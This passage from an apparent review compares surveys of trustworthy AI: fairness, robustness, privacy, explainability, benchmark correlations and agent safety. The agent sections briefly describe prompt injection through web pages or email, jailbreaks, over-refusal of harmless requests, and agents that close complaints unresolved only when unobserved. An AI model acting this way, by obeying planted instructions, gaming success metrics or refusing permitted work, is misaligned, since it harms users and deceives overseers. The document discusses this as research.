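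The arrows in the graph show which influences exist, but not which are fair. Insurance affects readmission in this example, and Binkyte and colleagues block this influence because they regard it as an unfair proxy for age. A hospital that wanted to offer extra help to poorly insured patients might prefer to keep it. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some disputes about fairness are about values, and that a graph can make these disputes explicit but can't resolve them.

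### The simulated hospitals

To test the idea, Binkyte and colleagues generated 6,000 artificial patients from these equations, trained five models on 70% of them and tested the models on the rest. They averaged the results over five random seeds. To test robustness, they retrained the models without patients from one of the three hospitals, then tested them on that hospital's patients. The artifact averages 3.0 at that hospital, compared with 0 and 1.5 at the other two, and the hospital's policy lowers the risk of readmission instead of raising it.

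| Model | Inputs and training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Age, lab results, artifact, insurance | Competitive accuracy; worst on fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | The same inputs with random noise added | Less accurate; an attacker can still infer insurance |
| Fairness penalty | No age; a penalty if average predictions differ by age group | Fair, but less accurate and more reliant on the artifact |
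| Partial causal knowledge | No age; extra simulated hospitals, and patients with their insurance redrawn | Best on robustness; second overall |
| Full causal graph | Lab results and hospital only | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

Three of the causal graph's four first places follow largely from how Binkyte and colleagues measured the properties. They define explainability as the share of variation in the predictions that comes from approved features. The model uses only approved features, so it scores a perfect 1.0, as they acknowledge. They measure fairness by changing a patient's insurance and recording how much the prediction moves. The model never receives insurance as an input, so its predictions don't change and its fairness score is also perfect.

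To test privacy, Binkyte and colleagues simulate an attacker who sees each patient's lab results and prediction and tries to infer her insurance. Their definition of privacy, however, concerns whether a person's record was in the training data. With this attacker, fairness and privacy both depend on insurance, so removing insurance improves both, and the simulation can't show what happens when the two conflict. They reply that the graph is useful because it shows when one change will serve two goals, and that other attacks would probably favour formal privacy methods.

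The accuracy result is more surprising because insurance has as large a coefficient as lab results in the equation for readmission, so leaving it out should make predictions worse. One possible explanation is that only this model received the hospital as an input, while the others had to infer it from the artifact. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a developer with the graph would know to include the hospital. That may be true, but giving all five models the hospital would have separated the benefit of the extra input from that of blocking the right paths.

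### When nobody knows the graph

The most serious objection is that developers seldom know the right causal graph. In the simulation, Binkyte and colleagues wrote the equations and gave the model the true graph. A real hospital would have to get the graph from experts, who may disagree, or from programs that infer causes from data. Those programs require strong assumptions and work poorly on noisy data.

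Binkyte and colleagues reply that a partial causal graph can be enough, and that language models can help experts fill in the rest. They also point to methods that don't require an explicit graph, such as training on data from many different hospitals. Their second-best model used this approach and outperformed the full causal model at the unfamiliar hospital. But its developers still had to know that insurance was an unfair proxy for age and how the two were related. These methods can also fail if every hospital has the same misleading pattern, because nothing in the training data then shows that the pattern is misleading.

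None of the simulations used a wrong graph, which could make a model unfair without lowering its fairness score. Suppose poorly insured patients get treatment later, so their lab results are worse. If the graph has no arrow from insurance to lab results, the developer will keep the lab results as a legitimate influence, and part of the effect of insurance will reach the prediction through them. The model's fairness score would still be perfect, because the test changes a patient's insurance while holding the lab results fixed.

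Evidence from real data is also less encouraging for robustness. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original setting and in new ones. In theory, causal features should keep working when conditions change. Nastl and Hardt say their results do not refute this theory but suggest that data of this kind seldom meet its assumptions, and they put the burden of proof on supporters of causal methods.

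That study tested accuracy, so it does little to weaken the case for fairness. A hospital might block the influence of insurance because it considers that influence wrong, even if predictions become less accurate. Binkyte and colleagues call causality "the solution" in their full title but claim less in the text. They say causal methods can reduce or resolve conflicts, that some tensions may be impossible to remove, and that their single set of equations is a proof of concept.

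### Several properties as limits on one problem

A developer who doesn't know the causes can still state how much of each property she wants. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods that turn these requirements into a mathematical problem. Combinatorial optimization means finding the best choice among many separate options, such as which features or rules to include in a model. The developer specifies a quantity to minimize, usually the number of errors, and limits that every acceptable solution must satisfy.

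These methods are promising because many different models are often almost equally accurate on the same data, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. Some of these models may be much simpler or fairer than the rest, and a developer can choose one of those with little loss of accuracy.

Suppose a bank approves an applicant if she satisfies at least one of a set of rules. Vidal and Ferry give a formulation that limits the total length of the rules, so that people can read them. Adding a limit on the difference in approval rates between groups A and B gives

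minimize errors(u)

subject to Σ cₖuₖ ≤ γ,

|rate_A(u) − rate_B(u)| ≤ δ,

uₖ = 0 or 1 for every rule k.

Here uₖ is 1 if the bank uses rule k, cₖ is the number of conditions in that rule, γ is the maximum number of conditions, and δ is the largest acceptable gap. With three candidate rules, the bank has eight options. The figures are for 100 invented applicants in each group, and no applicant satisfies more than one rule.

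| Rules used | Errors (of 200) | Conditions | Approved, A | Approved, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 44% | 11% | 33 |
| 2 | 86 | 1 | 6% | 30% | 24 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 41 | 2 | 50% | 41% | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 53 | 3 | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| 2 and 3 | 74 | 3 | 18% | 36% | 18 |
| All | 29 | 4 | 62% | 47% | 15 |

If the bank allows at most three conditions and a gap of 10 points, its best option is rules 1 and 2, with 41 errors. Relaxing only one limit doesn't help, because using all three rules takes a fourth condition and produces a gap of more than 10 points. Relaxing both reduces the errors to 29, which the bank would not discover by studying fairness and simplicity separately. If it insists on a gap below 6 points, it has to refuse everyone.

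The method shows how much each limit worsens the result, but people still have to choose γ and δ, just as they have to choose the weights in a combined score.

### Why exact answers are hard to find

Each additional rule doubles the number of options. A computer that checks a billion options a second would need about 13 days for 50 rules and 38 million years for 80. Many of these problems are NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly.

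Specialized programs called solvers avoid checking every option. For instance, if a combination of rules exceeds the limit on length, a solver can discard every larger combination that contains it. It can also discard a group of options once it has proved that none can beat the best answer so far. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one common class of problem between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

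Fairness makes the problem even harder because the solver has to count decisions in each group. Some researchers replace the count with an easier quantity, the covariance between a person's group and the model's score. This makes the problem much faster to solve, but a low covariance does not guarantee equal approval rates.

Robustness is even harder to prove, because a proof has to cover every change to an input within the limit. According to Vidal and Ferry, the standard exact formulations can handle neural networks with up to a few thousand units. Newer methods that combine quick estimates with a search can handle tens of thousands, but these networks are still far smaller than a large language model. Exact methods are therefore most useful for small models such as decision trees and rule lists, and a bank that wants proof may have to choose a simpler model.

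Vidal and Ferry cover more than 300 works, which they describe as a representative rather than systematic selection. Like Liu and colleagues, they organize most of the survey by property, and give one paragraph of the final discussion to trade-offs between properties. The joint work they describe mainly combines accuracy with fairness and simplicity. One program, FairCORELS, produces a series of rule lists with different balances of accuracy and fairness, so a developer can see the available choices. They found far fewer studies that use these methods to protect privacy.

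They also review work that combines explainability and robustness. A bank might tell an applicant that she would get a loan if she paid off $2,000 of debt. By the time she has done so, the bank may have retrained its model, and the new model may reject her application. Several researchers therefore look for the smallest change that would still work after retraining. Forel and colleagues, for example, require the advice to remain valid with a chosen probability. The applicant usually has to make a larger change, because she must end up further from the boundary between approval and refusal.

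### Robustness and explainability in digital health

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* sets out to analyse robustness and explainability together, which its authors say earlier reviews had not done systematically for healthcare. However, it mostly covers them separately. Two tables list 17 methods for robustness, such as reconstructing data from a broken sensor or adding synthetic patients when a disease is rare. Another table lists 10 methods of explanation, including LIME and SHAP. No method appears in both sets, and the text discusses the two properties in separate sections.

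AIMEN, a system that predicts complications during childbirth, comes closest to treating several properties together. Its developers added synthetic patients because they had too few cases, and used counterfactual explanations to show which changes might lower the risk. The review describes both features but does not report whether the synthetic patients made the explanations better or worse.

A joint analysis would examine, for example, what happens to a model's explanation when a heart-rate sensor fails and a program fills in the missing readings. The model may stay accurate, but its explanation could show a doctor that the prediction depends mainly on a heart rate that nobody measured. A similar question applies to the review's own network, which was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and does so with 82% accuracy. The review shows heat maps for three images but does not report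 whether the maps would stay the same if the images came from a different scanner.

The evaluation section has a similar gap. Its introduction lists robustness as a key measure, but the section gives formulas only for trust and for qualities of explanations, such as how many features a counterfactual changes. A hospital could use the review to choose a method for each property, but would have to find out for itself how the methods work together.

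### Counting the surveys in the special issue

The *ACM Computing Surveys* special issue gives a rough idea of how common each approach is among surveys. Calegari and colleagues reported 29 accepted papers in their first introduction, but *Introduction to Special Issue on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (Part II)* gives the total as 28, and each part contains 14. The counts below group the 28 papers by the properties the editors mention when describing them.

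| Properties in the description | 2024 half | 2025 half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Several | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| None in particular | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The last row includes surveys of engineering practice, datasets and trust in teams of people and machines.

Only two of the seven surveys that cover several properties are described as focusing on how one property affects another. Li and Li survey trade-offs, and Barrainkua and colleagues examine how to keep a model fair when the data change, which involves both fairness and robustness. The other five cover combinations such as security and privacy in virtual worlds, or robustness, privacy and governance in distributed systems. The survey by Chander and colleagues covers explainability and robustness, the same pair as the digital health review. The editors say the survey bridges the two properties, but describe it mainly as an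 examination of current technologies for both.

Some of the classifications are debatable. A stricter reader might assign the survey by Barrainkua and colleagues to fairness alone, which would leave six in this group. The share covering several properties is a quarter, higher than the 12% of abstracts in CSET's keyword count that mention more than one term. This is unsurprising because surveys have a wider scope than most papers and the editors had invited work on tensions between properties.

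The editors' descriptions are only a few sentences long, so they can also omit that a paper treats several properties together. The editors describe the review by Tocchetti and colleagues as a survey of robustness, and it counts here as covering one property, although it also deals with explainability and fairness.

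## Reviews of trustworthiness in language models and agents

Most of the reviews described so far cover models that give one kind of answer, such as a credit score or a diagnosis, but a large language model can write about almost anything. An agent uses a language model to plan a task and carry it out over many steps, with tools such as email or a web browser. Reviewers have changed their lists of properties to fit both.

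### 2,006 publications and 68 close readings

*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, by de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, covers what researchers mean by trustworthiness in language models and what they suggest doing about it. On 21 February 2025, the reviewers searched one database, Web of Science, for peer-reviewed papers from 2019 onwards that combined a term for language models or generative AI with a word beginning "trust" or "ethic". They kept 2,006 papers, of which 3 were from 2019 and 1,434 from 2024. They mapped the whole collection with software, then examined by hand the 68 papers whose abstracts contained a word beginning "trust".

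Those 68 are only 3% of the collection, a surprisingly small share given that "trust" was one of the two search topics. The three most cited papers in the collection discuss the uses and risks of ChatGPT in education, business and healthcare. The map therefore seems to show debate about using chatbots more than research on making them trustworthy.

De Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that the discussion moved from "responsible AI" in 2023 and 2024 to "trustworthiness" in 2025, which they call a rebranding. But their data for 2025 consist of 213 papers from less than eight weeks. They also left out preprints, where much of the research on language models first appears.

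### Eighteen definitions and twenty strategies

Of the 68 papers, 18 define trust or trustworthiness, at least implicitly. Some of the definitions describe the system and others describe the user.

| Definition | Describes |
|---|---|
| Being ready for real use and able to withstand attack | The system |
| Recognizing when there is too little evidence to answer | The system |
| Believing that a statement is credible or accurate | The user |
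| Believing that the AI gives reliable information and considers one's interests | The user |

De Cerqueira and colleagues note that the 18 papers include four that give no explicit or formal definition and a fifth that objects to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it makes software sound human. They also say that most of the papers build on Mayer and colleagues' model of ability, benevolence and integrity, but their table shows this for only six. One of the six adds predictability, which is relevant to chatbots because they can answer the same question differently each time.

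They most often associate trustworthiness with transparency (12 mentions), explainability (9) and reliability (9), followed by privacy (6), fairness (5) and robustness (4). They say the counts come from their list of synonyms for the 18 papers, but in the published list transparency appears for only five papers and explainability for two, so the ranking is hard to rely on.

The reviewers' main criticism is that lists of properties describe what a model should be like but not how developers can make it so. They found 20 practical strategies in 19 papers. The most common are fine-tuning (six papers), which is further training on chosen examples, and retrieval-augmented generation (four papers), in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. Developers are responsible for 16 of the 20 strategies. Twelve apply after the initial training, which the reviewers attribute to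 the cost of that training.

The gap is clearest for privacy, which comes up often in the definitions but is not an aim of any of the 20 strategies. One strategy, the use of a blockchain, is meant to improve security. About two thirds are meant to improve explainability or transparency.

The review doesn't report how well the strategies work and leaves testing them to future research. It also doesn't consider their side effects. For example, a hospital might connect a chatbot to patient records to make its answers more reliable, but the chatbot could then reveal private information to the wrong person.

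De Cerqueira and colleagues also warn of "ethics washing", in which organizations adopt the language of ethics to resist binding laws. They may be right, but the warning is an argument rather than a finding of the review, because they did not study how companies behave.

### What language models added to the list

Two early schemes show how the list of categories changed. *Trustworthy LLMs*, a 2023 survey by Liu, Yao and colleagues, has seven categories, according to De Cerqueira and colleagues. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, proposes eight principles but tests only six, according to *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The pairing in the table is approximate.

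| *Trustworthy LLMs* (2023) | TrustLLM (2024) |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Truthfulness |
| Safety; resistance to misuse | Safety |
| Fairness | Fairness |
| Robustness | Robustness |
| Adherence to social norms | Machine ethics |
| Explainability and reasoning | Transparency (not tested) |
| No separate category | Privacy |
| No separate category | Accountability (not tested) |

Truthfulness extends the older idea of accuracy. A developer can check a model's diagnosis against the known disease, but a chatbot can invent a court case that no test set covers. Models need resistance to misuse because the user may intend harm. Safety now covers the content of an answer as well as system failures, so correct instructions for making a poison are truthful but unsafe.

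Researchers have added further properties for particular uses. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests language models for use in mental health on eight properties, including recognizing a crisis and resisting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A polite chatbot could still do serious harm by agreeing with a patient's delusion. None of the models tested did well on all eight.

Gupta and colleagues classified all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, an annual workshop on trustworthy language processing, by main topic to follow the change over time. A paper could have more than one main topic.

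| Main topic | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 11 | 27 |
| Robustness | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| Explainability | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Fairness | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Ethics and safety | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Privacy | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Gupta and colleagues call fairness the most stable topic, but the share of workshop papers with fairness as a main topic fell from 31% in the first two years to 15% in 2026, as the workshop grew from 8 papers a year to 41.

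They also say that in 2024 the workshop moved from studying properties in isolation to studying how those properties interact. Their published labels give this only modest support. Only 19 of the 144 papers (13%) have more than one main topic: four from 2024, one from 2025, ten from 2026 and the rest from earlier years. That is close to the 12% in CSET's keyword count, which ended in 2021. Only one of the 19 combines fairness with robustness. The labels miss some relevant work, because they come from titles and abstracts, and a paper on the trade-off between fairness and computing costs counts only as fairness.

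### New meanings for fairness, robustness and explainability

An open conversation has no approval rate, so researchers measure the fairness of a language model indirectly. Some tests describe a situation involving people from two groups and check whether the model fills in missing facts with a stereotype. Others ask for predictions about people and measure how strongly the predictions depend on group. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, use a statistic called Cramér's V for this. With two groups and two outcomes,

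V = √(χ² / n),

where n is the number of people and χ² measures how far the results are from what would be expected if group made no difference. The fairness score is 1 − V. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women with the same qualifications. Then χ² is 8, V is 0.2 and the score is 80 out of 100, which sounds better than a gap of 20 percentage points.

Gupta and colleagues also count toxic language as a fairness problem, since it may target marginalized groups. This widens the older idea of fairness, which covers only differences between groups and so excludes toxicity directed equally at everyone.

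Robustness now includes resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, for example by writing a forbidden request in code. Unlike a classifier that gives a wrong answer because an image was altered, a jailbroken chatbot may give an accurate answer to a request it should have refused, which makes robustness hard to separate from safety. When a person and two language models classified the workshop papers separately, the models' agreement with the person was 0.51 and 0.53 for ethics and safety, compared with 0.78 and 0.89 for fairness (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

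One approach to explainability relies on the reasoning that language models write out. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that this written reasoning can be an unreliable record for auditors even when it helps a model reach the right answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about whether larger models give more faithful accounts of their reasoning.

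The other approach, mechanistic interpretability, studies a model's internal activity, often by changing part of it to see the effect. It accounts for most of the recent rise in explainability papers at TrustNLP. In one of these papers, changing a single layer easily damaged a model's recall of facts but rarely repaired it. Such work may help developers find faults, but it is of little help to an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her loan.

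### How scores on different properties relate

Deniz and colleagues tested 121 language models with 46 tests in nine areas, including robustness, fairness, privacy and safety, but not explainability. They calculated correlations between the scores across models. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

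| Pair of scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Resisting altered inputs; coping with unfamiliar styles | 0.75 |
| Avoiding false statements; writing secure code | 0.73 |
| Giving safe answers; protecting privacy | 0.38 |
| Giving safe answers; answering harmless requests | −0.22 |
| Resisting jailbreaks; answering harmless requests | −0.39 |

They call the negative correlations a "safety tax" because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Claude 3.5 had the highest score for safe answers (99.3) but scored only 67.2 for answering harmless requests. Models vary widely around this tendency, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation between them.

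Deniz and colleagues also conclude that privacy is largely independent of the other properties and that ordinary safety training does not address it. Privacy does correlate only weakly with the other eight scores, at 0.13 on average, ignoring sign. But its correlation with safe answers is 0.38, almost as strong as the safety tax correlation, so the claim about safety training goes too far.

Similar overall scores can hide large differences, as these four models show. All four are now well behind the leading models.

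| Model | Jailbreaks | Privacy | Fairness | Harmless requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 98.5 | 78.7 | 62.7 | 82.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 91.1 | 67.5 | 94.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 76.3 |

The overall scores differ by at most 6 points, but the privacy scores differ by up to 43. GPT-5 scored 22 points lower on privacy than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Privacy scores fell by at least 2 points between generations in five of the seven model families that Deniz and colleagues compared. They first say that greater capability degrades privacy, then accept that the decline isn't inevitable, because it did not happen with Grok. Their overall score is a poor measure of capability, since it averages the nine trustworthiness scores. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured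 capability separately, in models that handle images as well as text, and found a correlation of 0.69 with overall trustworthiness.

Comparing versions of the same model is more informative than correlating scores across different models, which can't show how improving one property affects another. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports scores for a small Google model before and after pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters so that it needs less computation to run. The fairness score fell from 45% to 24% in one pruned version and rose to 55% in another. Robustness fell by 5 to 7 points in both, so a developer who checked only robustness would have missed the larger changes in fairness.

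Deniz and colleagues made a similar comparison for distillation, which trains one model on the output of another. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into one base model cut its score for robustness to altered inputs from 56.9 to 2.6. They attribute this to overconfident predictions that small changes can overturn. However, guessing would score far above 2.6 on the test tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, so the distilled model may often have failed to give a usable answer, for instance because its reasoning ran past the length limit.

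### Reviews of agents

Small error rates matter more for agents because errors accumulate. If an agent makes a serious error in 1% of its steps, and the errors are independent, it has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-step task without one. An early error can also cause later ones. Reviewers therefore want tests of the whole sequence of actions as well as the result.

Three reviews from 2026 divide the subject differently. Two of them, by Syed and colleagues (2026) and Mostafavi (2026), share the main title *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

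| Review | Dimensions | Place of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and colleagues | Safety and robustness; alignment and human oversight; transparency and auditability; privacy and data governance; regulatory compliance | None of its own |
| Mostafavi | Security; safety and robustness; privacy; explainability and verifiability; fairness; accountability | One of six |
| *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* | Safety and robustness; privacy and system security | Background |

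Syed and colleagues add alignment, which concerns whether an agent pursues what people intended. Their examples include an agent that sends spam when told to increase email responses, and one that deletes files still in use because their names contain "old". They list a loan decision that nobody can audit as a failure of transparency, but an unfair one has no obvious place in their scheme unless it breaks a law or counts as a failure of alignment.

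Mostafavi keeps fairness but extends it. An agent that handles customer requests should not make some groups wait longer or suffer more errors. Agents that bid against each other should not learn to fix prices, which concerns markets more than discrimination. LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction, so for explainability Mostafavi wants a record linking every action to the reasoning, memories and observations that led to it. Syed and colleagues similarly expect regulators to care more about reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls and approvals than about reading its reasoning.

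Prompt injection shows that some of the properties are closely connected in agents. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and the agent obeys it while working on another task. The attack can test both robustness, because the attacker has altered the input, and privacy, because the instruction may be to send out confidential data. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 30 agents on 1,054 such cases, in which an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model, obeyed the attacker about a quarter of the time.

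*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* follows risks through five stages: perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning. It also explains why robustness isn't enough for safety. An agent with the wrong objective can keep working well in new conditions, and its robustness then makes it cause harm more consistently.

The reviews still contain little on how one property affects another. Mostafavi highlights three trade-offs, between security and speed, privacy and usefulness, and safety and autonomy. Each weighs a property against performance or independence, rather than weighing two of the six dimensions against each other. Syed and colleagues complain, based on a narrative review rather than a count, that separate communities study safety, alignment, privacy, explainability and governance. They propose a six-phase development process to bring the topics together, but nobody has tested the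 process yet.

### Misaligned goals

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), a research agenda for projects the organization may fund, uses the term even more broadly. Its three aims are to understand and predict misaligned goals, to develop tests and remedies that keep working in new conditions, and to oversee systems more capable than the people in charge of them, including groups of interacting agents. The aims do not include fairness or privacy.

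Schmidt Sciences uses "goal" to mean whatever a system's behavior shows it reliably steers towards, without assuming that the system has intentions like a person's. Suppose a company trains a customer service agent to resolve complaints and measures success by how many it closes. The agent may learn to close complaints without resolving them. If it does this only when nobody is reading the conversations, tests with human reviewers will miss the problem.

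The agenda therefore covers whether a test measures the right thing, whether it predicts behavior in real use, and whether it still works once developers train models to pass it. According to Gupta and colleagues, some TrustNLP researchers have proved that a model can pass every test of its answers and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking training update.

There is a good case that alignment research extends the older field of trustworthy AI. A model that recognizes pneumonia from a hospital's label on the X-ray has, like a misaligned model, learned something that works in training and fails elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences links misalignment to such shortcuts, and to older work on robustness in engineering and incomplete contracts in law. Syed and colleagues group alignment with privacy and transparency in a single scheme. De Cerqueira and colleagues go further and regard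 much of the new vocabulary as new names for old ethical ideas.

The argument for treating research on misaligned goals as a different subject is that its researchers ask different questions. Work on fairness and privacy aims to protect particular people from a system with a known task. Researchers studying misaligned goals ask what a system will do when its task, tools or opportunities change, perhaps in ways its overseers can't check. Schmidt Sciences describes this as a shift from asking whether a model will generalize to asking what it will "optimize under pressure or when constraints change". A team could make progress on the latter question without learning anything about accuracy gaps between ethnic groups.

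The first view is more convincing where the two kinds of work depend on each other. A bank can measure a loan model's accuracy gap on past borrowers because the model doesn't behave differently when tested. If an agent might behave differently, the bank can't rely on its fairness score without the evaluation research that Schmidt Sciences wants to fund. The second view is a useful warning for anyone who counts papers. As work on misaligned goals joins the literature on "trustworthy AI", the share of papers about fairness can fall even while their number rises.

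## How the classifications agree and differ

Fairness, explainability, robustness and privacy appear in nearly every general list of properties. Liu et al., Li et al., Wu et al., Kowald et al., Cresswell and Binkyte et al. all include these four, and Binkyte et al. treat each as a demand for stability. The lists differ more on other properties. For example, only Cresswell includes uncertainty, and only Kowald et al. give human oversight equal standing with the other properties.

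The table compares 11 reviews. One of them, *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024), sorts ways of evaluating AI by the seven European requirements.

| Review | Organized by | Source of the list | Trust | Explainability | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamola and colleagues | Industry; type of explanation | EU requirements, by one account | Result of explanation | Main subject | Problem to solve | Problem to solve |
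| Liu and colleagues | Property | EU guidelines | Result of all six properties | Own chapter | Own chapter | With safety |
| Li and colleagues | Stage and property | Principles from companies, academics and public bodies | Result of all eight properties | Technical requirement | Ethical requirement | Technical requirement |
| Wu and colleagues | Level of trust | 1998 article on trust, for the levels | Basis of the scheme | Articulate trust | Articulate trust | Authentic trust (with safety) or basic trust (with reliability) |
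| McCormack and Bendechache | EU requirement | EU guidelines | Under human oversight | Under transparency | Own requirement | Beside safety; excludes attacks |
| Rismani and colleagues | Ethical principle | 2019 synthesis of AI ethics | One of 11 principles | Under transparency | One of 11 principles | Absent |
| Kowald and colleagues | Requirement | Earlier literature | Result of all six requirements | With transparency | Own requirement | With accuracy |
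| Probasco and colleagues | Keyword | NIST framework | One keyword | One keyword | One keyword | One keyword |
| Benk and colleagues | Research field | No list of properties | Main subject | A perception of users | Not listed | Not listed |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | Theme | The 43 papers reviewed | Attitude of users | With transparency | Under ethics | With reliability |
| Cresswell | Pair of properties | Author's selection | Result of all five properties | One of five | One of five | One of five |

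The "one account" in the first row comes from McCormack and Bendechache. They say that Chamola and colleagues examine AI using the seven European requirements, although the Chamola review also covers pricing and expense.

Most of the reviews give fairness its own heading but differ in what they include under it. McCormack and Bendechache include accessible design and whether the people affected had a say in the system. *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (Dacon, 2023) uses fairness as a broad principle that, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, covers accountability and the well-being of society and the environment. A fairness score based on one scheme could therefore leave out most of what another includes.

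### One paper in several places

Suppose a team publishes a paper on a loan model. They train the model to resist small falsehoods in applications, such as an income overstated by 3%. They measure the accuracy gap between applicants under 30 and those over 60, and they attach an explanation to every refusal.

| Scheme | Resisting false applications | Accuracy gap by age | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
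| Liu and colleagues | Safety and robustness | Fairness | Explainability |
| Li and colleagues (stages) | Algorithm design | Development | Algorithm design |
| Wu and colleagues | Authentic or basic trust | Articulate trust | Articulate trust |
| McCormack and Bendechache | Safety and risk | Group fairness | Transparency |

The paper falls under three headings in Liu and colleagues' survey. Li and colleagues place two of its three parts, adversarial training and explanation methods, under algorithm design, so an engineer designing a model would find them together. They treat fairness benchmarks as part of development, so the third part, which measures the gap, goes there.

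Cresswell would place the paper under three of the ten pairs (robustness with fairness, robustness with explainability, and fairness with explainability), but only if the team reported how one property affected another, for instance by giving the accuracy gap before and after the training.

A keyword count may miss a relevant paper. If an abstract described "a credit model that withstands manipulated applications, performs evenly across ages and explains each refusal", it would contain none of the 13 terms that Probasco and colleagues searched for. Their published list has "robustness" but not "robust", and "explainability" and "explainable" but not "explains", so whether a paper is counted also depends on how the search handled related words. The paper could still appear in Toney and Probasco's map through its citations, but in only one cluster.

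According to McCormack and Bendechache, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how accurate those systems are for particular groups. McCormack and Bendechache count this as a measure of fairness, but a bank's compliance team might reasonably file the same figure under accuracy.

### Trust as a property, a total or a response

Some reviews list trust, or something close to it, alongside properties of the system. Rismani and colleagues include trust among their 11 principles. *Towards Risk-Free Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of AI in decision-making, lists people's acceptance of AI as a requirement, along with robustness and fairness. This is a problem because acceptance can increase without any change to the system. For example, a bank could increase acceptance of its loan model by advertising it.

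McCormack and Bendechache partly avoid the problem by putting users' trust under human oversight, in a group of criteria about the relationship between people and AI. The group also covers whether users understand the system and are satisfied with it. This at least separates questions about users from tests of the model.

Other reviewers treat trustworthiness as the combination of all the properties. Cresswell calls achieving them all at once the "ultimate goal" of the field. NIST is less demanding and asks developers to balance the characteristics it lists according to the system. A mail-sorting machine that nobody can explain falls short of Cresswell's goal but could be acceptable under NIST's approach.

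*The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) also criticizes the many authors who describe trust as the overall aim of fairness, accountability and transparency but assume that everyone means the same thing by it. An applicant's trust that a bank will keep her records private differs from a loan officer's trust in a credit score, and different properties matter to each.

Benk and colleagues study trust as a human response rather than a property of software. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) goes further, treating trust as a moral relationship that developers can't add after a system is in use. It recommends designing systems with their users from the start. For the loan model, this might mean asking older applicants, before anyone collects the data, what they would consider a fair decision.

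The human response is the clearest of these meanings, because it keeps people's trust separate from the quality of the system.

### Explainability as an end or a means

Reviewers also disagree about what explanations are for. Chamola and colleagues present them as the way to build trustworthy AI. Liu and colleagues give explainability the same status as fairness and privacy, but also say that people need to analyse AI to minimize risks, which makes explainability a means of checking the other properties.

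Li and colleagues show how explanations can be both a means and an end in themselves. Bank executives want explanations of a credit system so that they can find its defects, and thorough testing might serve that purpose instead. Rejected applicants want to know why the bank refused them and what they could do to qualify. They may feel entitled to reasons even if the bank has proved that its model is accurate and fair.

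The two purposes call for different tests. An explanation for the executives has to match what the model does, even if only an expert can read it, while the applicant needs one she can understand and act on. If most methods serve experts, a review that counts both kinds as "explainability" can make the field look better developed than it is.

If applicants are owed an explanation, explainability is also close to fairness. In Canada, procedural fairness includes a right to be told the reasons for a decision. Wu and colleagues group explainability and fairness in a class they call justice, and describe something explainable as justifiable and acceptable.

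The boundary between transparency and accountability is also unclear. A log of how the model reached each decision could help explain the decisions or help an auditor check them. The European guidelines mention such records under transparency, but McCormack and Bendechache move traceability to accountability, so the same log would count towards a different requirement.

### Robustness beside safety, security or accuracy

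Much of the disagreement about robustness goes back to the European requirement for "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT, a European project on data protection, notes that this requirement has four parts: resilience to attack and security; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability and reproducibility. Later authors have separated these parts in different ways.

The reviews differ on whether robustness includes resistance to attack. In a model that assesses loan applications, for example, applicants who lie about their incomes are attacking the model, while a recession that lowers everyone's income is an ordinary change in conditions. Kowald and colleagues pair robustness with accuracy and define it as the ability to function in unexpected circumstances, which could cover both. McCormack and Bendechache reserve "robustness" for changes such as the recession and put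 resistance to attack under "safety and risk". Li and colleagues count both as robustness, but say that handling changes such as the recession is also a problem of generalization.

Dacon puts robustness and reliability in one category and safety and security in another. Altered inputs come up under the first and attacks that exploit weaknesses under the second, so adversarial training could go in either.

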